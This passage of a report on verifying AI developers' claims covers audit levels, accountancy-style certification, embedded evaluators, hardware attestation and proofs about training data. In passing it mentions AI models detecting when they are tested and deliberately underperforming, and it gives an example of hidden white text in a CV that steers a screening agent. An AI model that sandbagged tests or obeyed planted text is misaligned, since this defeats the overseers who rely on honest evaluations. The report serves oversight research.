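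Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites gain more from a seal than famous shops do, so a seal that is easy to get attracts the wrong applicants. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. The safety tests did not measure exactly what TRUSTe promised, which was mostly that a site followed its privacy policy. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe settled. If companies can make repeated private attempts to earn a badge for their AI documentation, the badge could attract the same kind of applicant. Researchers could check this by comparing products with and without a badge in independent tests.

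### CE marks and breast implants

European manufacturers of most toys and electrical goods declare for themselves that their products meet safety law, then apply the CE mark that high-risk AI systems will also carry. In 2017 the European Commission reported that, among products inspectors had examined, 32% of toys, 58% of electronics and 40% of personal protective equipment broke the rules on safety or consumer information. In 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported that inspectors had checked over 2,400 consumer products for hazardous substances and found breaches in 18% of them. Among the electrical devices the figure was 52%, mostly because of lead in the solder.

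These figures overstate the failure rate among goods in shops because inspectors look for suspicious goods, and some of the Commission's failures involved missing information rather than danger. They still show that many manufacturers sign declarations that a routine laboratory test would contradict. Products with outside assessment did not clearly do better. An outside body must examine the design of much protective equipment, yet inspectors found more faults in it than in toys, though they may have chosen the two groups differently.

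The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly outside assessment can fail. Breast implants were too risky for self-declaration, so PIP needed approval from a notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. It got approval for implants with medical-grade silicone, then filled many of them with a cheaper, unapproved gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

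TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times over about ten years and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder went to prison. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

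EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of the riskier medical devices without notice at least once every five years, and to test samples. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who reads an AI company's procedures but never runs the model is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. A dishonest developer could show the auditor one model and sell another. The swap would be easier to hide than barrels of the wrong gel, but also easier to detect if the auditor has access to both files, because comparing their digital fingerprints takes seconds.

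### When self-declaration works

Car safety in the United States is probably the best example of self-declaration working fairly well. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, but federal standards define the crash tests and the results a car must achieve. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys new cars from dealers and has laboratories test them. A maker whose cars fail must recall and repair them at its own expense. The requirements are clear, a test costs little compared with the sales at stake, checks are regular, and failure is expensive. Each of the other cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

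| | Clear requirement | Cheap test | Frequent checks | Real penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly on paper |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Yes | 20% of readings | A third less pay for inaccurate auditors |
| Defence contractors | Mostly | No | No | Occasional settlements |
| App privacy labels | Developers misread it | Yes | No | Rarely |
| European electrical goods | Yes | Yes | No | Weak against sellers abroad |
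| PIP implants | Yes | Yes, but TÜV Rheinland ordered none | Announced visits only | Prison, years later |

One missing condition can undermine the rest, because a penalty deters lying only in proportion to the chance of detection. Cheap tests can also mislead if the product can detect them. Volkswagen passed American emissions tests for years with software that detected the laboratory routine and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers discovered the excess pollution in 2014 by measuring cars on the road. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, so a regulator that always used the same test would learn less from it each year.

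Of the claims AI developers make, benchmark scores come closest to meeting these conditions. The questions and the scoring are fixed, and a full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than $30,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Self-declared scores could be quite reliable if an independent body reran a random 20% of them and published every result, but at present most developers risk little more than embarrassment for misreporting them.

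Claims about the fairness of hiring tools meet fewer of the conditions. An employer with enough applicants can calculate shortlisting rates by job in an afternoon. But the EU AI Act sets no maximum gap between women and men, and officials may rarely check, as New York's enforcement shows. Claims about training data are even worse, because hardly anyone outside the company traces the files to their sources.

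Statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models meet almost none of the conditions. Developers write their own thresholds. METR needed eleven weeks to assess a single question at Anthropic. California's fines are small for a company with billions in revenue. A developer may also change its model several times between yearly audits, whereas a car keeps roughly the same design for years.

Legislators could raise the fines and order random checks fairly quickly. It will probably take much longer to write a requirement for acceptable catastrophic risk that is as exact as Gujarat's limit on particles. Until one exists, honest experts will disagree about whether a developer's risk is acceptable.

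## How outsiders can verify a declaration

An outsider can already check whether a developer did what its documents say, even though experts may disagree for years about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The check's value depends largely on what the outsider is allowed to see and whether the developer can stop them from publishing it. The arrangements available in 2026 range from a few weeks of questioning a model to computer chips that sign test results.

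### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of frontier AI companies by how well they would detect mistakes and lies. An auditor at the lowest level accepts much of what the company writes without checking it, while one at the highest assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible |
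|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
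| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all computing, plus buildings and staff at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates for these upper two levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

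The levels are meant for frontier developers, but the maker of the applicant-ranking tool can serve as an example. At AAL-1, an auditor would run CVs through the tool and read the company's test report. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun the test on the original 20,000 applications, and could find out whether the company had picked its best result from several. If the company had secretly trained the tool on a second dataset, an AAL-2 audit would probably miss it because the auditor sees only samples, but an AAL-3 audit would probably catch it.

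Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even the lowest figure is more than thirty times what the European Commission expected it to cost to verify an ordinary high-risk system. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would get more work if companies followed this advice.

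A company can refuse to show an auditor something at any level. Following financial auditing practice, the paper recommends that the auditor assume the worst and report accordingly if the company has no good reason for refusing. This creates the penalty for silence that Grossman's argument predicts but ordinary readers often fail to impose.

### A procedure built on interviews

Most organisations that use AI are not frontier developers and need something simpler. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University that an outside professional could apply to an ordinary system. It has four parts:

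- A responsibility matrix sets out how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system.
- An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of these groups.
- A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", for many aspects of each stage.
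- A report template turns the results into one of four overall grades, with recommendations. The lowest grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The maturity matrix rates process and outcome separately. One aspect it covers is whether the system fits the way an organisation works. The maker of the applicant tool would earn the top rating for process by asking recruiters how they choose candidates and getting their agreement to the new system. But if recruiters still worked better without the tool, the outcome would rate as Lagging.

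The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool that a large private firm had built to tag business documents, and they interviewed four people who worked on it. The second was a system that a large public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved in it, including three users.

The interviews uncovered problems that a technical file would probably have left out. One leader at the private firm said managers had wanted to show they were "doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence the project was feasible. In one of the two projects, the team had not properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the result, and the organisation never deployed it. A user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive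 teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge was lost when earlier staff left.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation, and most thought the framework was sound and usable. But one found it too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

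This evidence is encouraging for the interviews but covers almost none of the rest of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials did not test the half of the matrix that rates outcomes. They interviewed none of the people the housing system affects. The people who designed the framework also applied it, so it is unclear whether another team would have given the same grades.

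Even two successes in a random sample of two would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 16%, at 95% confidence. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers found their experts through their own contacts and those people's contacts. They describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that proving effectiveness would take a randomised study over several years. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research, alongside NIST.

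### An accountant's report and quarterly attacks

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint commercial offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of two existing schemes.

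SOC 2 is an examination of the controls that protect a company's information systems. The company describes its system and declares that its controls meet criteria set by the AICPA. These always include security and may include others, such as confidentiality and privacy. An independent accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. In the more demanding version, the accountant tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. For a tool that shortlists applicants, the accountant might confirm that only authorised engineers can change it, but would have no reason to examine whom it shortlists.

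AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, is supposed to test what agents do. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, companies earn the certificate through quarterly red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. The audit firm Schellman describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. For example, a tester might hide white text on the white page of a CV, telling an agent that screens job applicants to rank that candidate first.

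The AICPA and AIUC describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still unproven. It is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy.

Companies already hold AIUC-1 certificates on their own, and KPMG's shows what the testing involves. According to CFO Dive, KPMG said that its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false answers and hidden instructions, and that these found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If an agent passes 900 tests without a serious failure, and the tests are a fair sample of its work, its true rate of serious failure is probably below 1 in 300. An agent that handles 30,000 requests a month could still fail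 seriously up to 100 times in that month. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, so success against 900 known tricks is weaker evidence that the agent would resist a new one.

Testing every quarter is better than issuing a yearly certificate, but agents can change faster than that. If a developer updates its agent every three weeks, it releases about four versions between rounds of tests, and most reach customers before the testers see them. A large change to the model or its tools should therefore trigger a new test.

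AIUC also has several roles, since it launched the standard, certifies agents against it and sells insurance for them. An insurer has a good reason to test carefully because it pays when an insured agent causes a covered loss. But the rejected applicants in the engineering example might never claim on anyone's policy, and a growing start-up may want more certified customers even if some are risky.

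### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work with internal information over a longer period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, Anthropic lets evaluators see the information and has them publish their conclusions. OpenAI set out its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

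| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, plus SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's for six METR staff, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, others have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently |
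| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions, cannot veto METR's reports | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and a workspace. This goes well beyond METR's earlier reviews of documents. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with an employee's access may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention, while a reviewer who relies on documents and answers has to know what to ask for.

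It matters that the company has no veto, because a company that can block reports will tend to block the bad ones, and readers then can't tell whether a missing report was unfavourable. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) gives this point the most prominence. But redactions can do some of the same damage, as they did to METR's October assessment.

OpenAI's power to request a delay is weaker than a veto, and a delay is sometimes sensible, for instance while engineers repair a security flaw. An assessor can presumably refuse, though this will be awkward for one that hopes for renewed access. A report that appears three months late can also be useless to customers, because OpenAI may already have replaced the model. Both companies could reduce these problems by publishing the number of redactions and the length of each delay, with reasons.

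Anthropic's chief executive compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to step aside.

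Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the criticism by banning vetoes. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly disputed the company's claims. But the objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic has already stopped one of METR's checks halfway through, whereas a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Employee-like access therefore has some features of AAL-3 but lacks the most important one, the authority to examine any system or decision the auditor chooses.

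Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes reports. The point is right, although Solaiman has an interest in what counts as a qualified evaluator because Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.

### Who pays, who is qualified and what they test

An assessor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids the worst of this conflict, but it still needs the developer's cooperation and must find other funding. Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company pay auditors at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they would accept cooling-off periods before staff move between auditor and developer, published terms of engagement, and auditors with several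 sources of income.

Supervising the auditors may be easier than changing who pays them. Accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work, and the AICPA has issued guidance to help reviewers spot poor SOC 2 reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Auditors of US listed companies answer to a stricter body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can fine them or bar them from the work. Its 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits with too little supporting evidence than its 2024 inspections did, the journal reports. Inspections may not be the only cause, but audits improved while companies were still paying their auditors, so payment by the client need not make audits worthless. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

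Even an honest audit can miss the main risk if its scope is too narrow, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Few buyers read the scope listed on a certificate, which is the usual safeguard. It would be better to follow their proposal, under which each report lists the assumptions behind its findings and a finding lapses automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, an AIUC-1 certificate could lapse when the developer connects its agent to a new payment system.

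Qualified assessors are also scarce, although many firms want to enter the market. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that accounting firms already offer services from risk assessments to tests of whether models meet performance criteria. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, and Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced in November 2026 that it had become a fully accredited assessor. These firms know how to gather evidence and stay independent, but few of their staff could tell whether a frontier model was deliberately underperforming in a test.

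Britain's government addressed the shortage in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The government had earlier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, but only 84 specialised in it. The roadmap identified weak quality control, missing skills and poor access to information as obstacles. In it, the government promised to convene a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information developers should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

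The roadmap described professional certification of assessors as a more promising first step than accrediting their firms, largely because there are too few agreed standards for accreditation. That order is reasonable. But the measures are voluntary, so a developer can still hire an unqualified firm, and a code of ethics does not change who pays the assessor. The guidance on access could matter most, because even an excellent assessor can verify little from marketing material.

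Assessors can also measure the wrong thing, which may be the hardest problem to fix. A SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 certificate and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could all be accurate for the applicant tool without showing the gap between women and men in engineering jobs. Auditors reduce this risk if they choose their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. An assessor who had talked to recruiters, as in the Carnegie Mellon procedure, would be more likely to think of comparing results by job.

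### Proving that a test took place

Assessors who can visit only occasionally would benefit from records that the developer can't alter between visits. Cryptographic attestation provides these, and can also show that a particular model produced a particular test result. AAL-4 depends on it. Applied to the applicant tool's fairness test, it would have four steps:

1. The company computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model, the 20,000 test applications and the test program. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 185f8db3. Changing one CV would change the fingerprint of the whole test file just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.
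2. The company lists the hashes in a dated record and signs it with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the company publishes the record before the test, it can't quietly swap the model or the applications afterwards.
3. The company runs the test in protected hardware, usually called a trusted execution environment. This is part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the computer's owner. The chip measures the software it has loaded, which means that it computes the software's hash. When the test finishes, the chip signs a report that contains this measurement, the hashes of the model and data, and the result. The signing key comes from the chip's manufacturer.
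4. An employer or regulator checks the proof. The verifier confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the hashes match those the company published, and that the measured software is the agreed test program. The verifier also supplies a random number beforehand and looks for it in the report, which prevents the company from presenting an old one.

If all the checks succeed, the verifier knows that this program ran this model on these applications and that the model shortlisted 18% of women and 19% of men. The verifier doesn't need access to the model or the CVs, which avoids the trade secret and privacy problems of sharing them.

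Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test, and neither has to show the other its files. A customer can later check that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. This would prevent a developer from passing the audit with one model and selling another, as the implant maker PIP did with its gel. The check works only if the developer also runs the model that serves customers in protected hardware.

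Running a test on protected hardware takes little extra time. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured language models on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and found that its protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. Trials with frontier developers are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a framework from the nonprofit OpenMined on H100 chips, but only with small systems that customers do not use.

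The guarantee also depends on the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and forged the reports that are supposed to prove a program ran in isolation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a stranger on the internet can't carry it out, but a developer that tests its model in its own data centre could. A verifier should therefore insist on a machine in another organisation's building, or on the inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples that AAL-4 includes.

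The hardware also doesn't stop a developer from collecting several genuine proofs and showing only the best. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the test data, or the developer should have to record every run in a public log that nobody can edit.

### Proofs about training data

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder, because training can take months and use trillions of words. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer keep a transcript containing the training code, hashes of the data in the order used, and copies of the model saved at intervals. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks that the results match the saved copies. The verifier can also test whether the model handles the data listed for its recent training unusually well, which would suggest that it was trained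 on that data.

A verifier is more likely to catch a false transcript when more of it is false. Suppose the transcript has 100 intervals and the verifier repeats 20 at random, which takes a fifth of the original computing power. If the developer faked ten intervals, the verifier has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer used a batch of purchased CVs in just one interval and left them out of the transcript, the verifier has a 20% chance of picking that interval.

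A verifier who repeats the training must see the data. A zero-knowledge proof removes this need, and the need to trust a chip maker. It proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing about the secret inputs. South and colleagues (2024) showed that such proofs can establish a model's score on a test while its weights stay private. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then proves that a model matching that commitment achieved the score.

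The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof, although checking one is quick.

| Method | What it was used on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware (Zhu and colleagues) | Typical queries to language models | Less than 7% extra time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output (Sun, Li and Zhang) | One run of a model with 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | One training step, on 16 images, of a model with 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |

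Sun, Li and Zhang published their result in *zkLLM* (2024). If the applicant tool used a model of the size they tested, and each of the 20,000 test applications needed a 15-minute proof, one machine would take 208 days to prove the fairness result. To shorten this, the company could use many machines or prove only a random sample of a few hundred answers.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) worked with an image model more than a thousand times smaller than the one in *zkLLM*. At their speed, proving a single training pass through 240,000 applications, 16 at a time, would take 15,000 steps and 156 days. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger than theirs and train on far more data. The researchers' proof took only 130 milliseconds to check, so a regulator could verify one on an ordinary laptop if a developer could ever produce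 it. Faster methods may well appear, but for now protected hardware and selective retraining are the realistic choices for large models.

### A valid signature on a false file

Signed records could make declarations easier to handle in bulk. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every AI system carry a manifest, a machine-readable file with standard measures of bias and energy use and a summary of where the data came from. The manifest is modeled on the list of components that accompanies much commercial software, a practice that spread after the US government began to require such lists from suppliers. A buyer's software could check thousands of manifests for missing entries in seconds. A signature on each manifest would prove who issued it and that nobody had changed it.

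Hashing and signing a file doesn't make its entries true. Suppose the applicant tool's training data includes 40,000 CVs that the company bought from a broker, and the people whose CVs they were never consented. The company keeps a consent file with 240,000 rows, one for each application. Before an audit, an engineer runs a script that writes "yes" in the consent column of every row. The company then hashes the file, signs the hash and publishes it.

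Of the file's 240,000 rows, 40,000 are false, but an employer who recomputes the hash and checks the signature will find that both are valid. These checks show that the company issued this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. Protected hardware would not catch the false rows, because a program that counted the consents would correctly report 240,000 out of 240,000, and the chip would sign that result. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm the same wrong total without revealing any rows to the employer.

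The signature still has some value because the company can't later replace the file and deny that it claimed consent for those 40,000 people. If one of them complains, an investigator can find that person's row and compare it with the broker's records, and the signed file becomes evidence against the company.

It would be better to collect signatures from those closest to the facts. Each of the eleven client employers could sign its own batch of applications and consent records before sending them to the company. An employer could still lie or make a mistake, but the company could no longer invent a consent by itself. The 40,000 purchased CVs would stand out because no employer would have signed for them.
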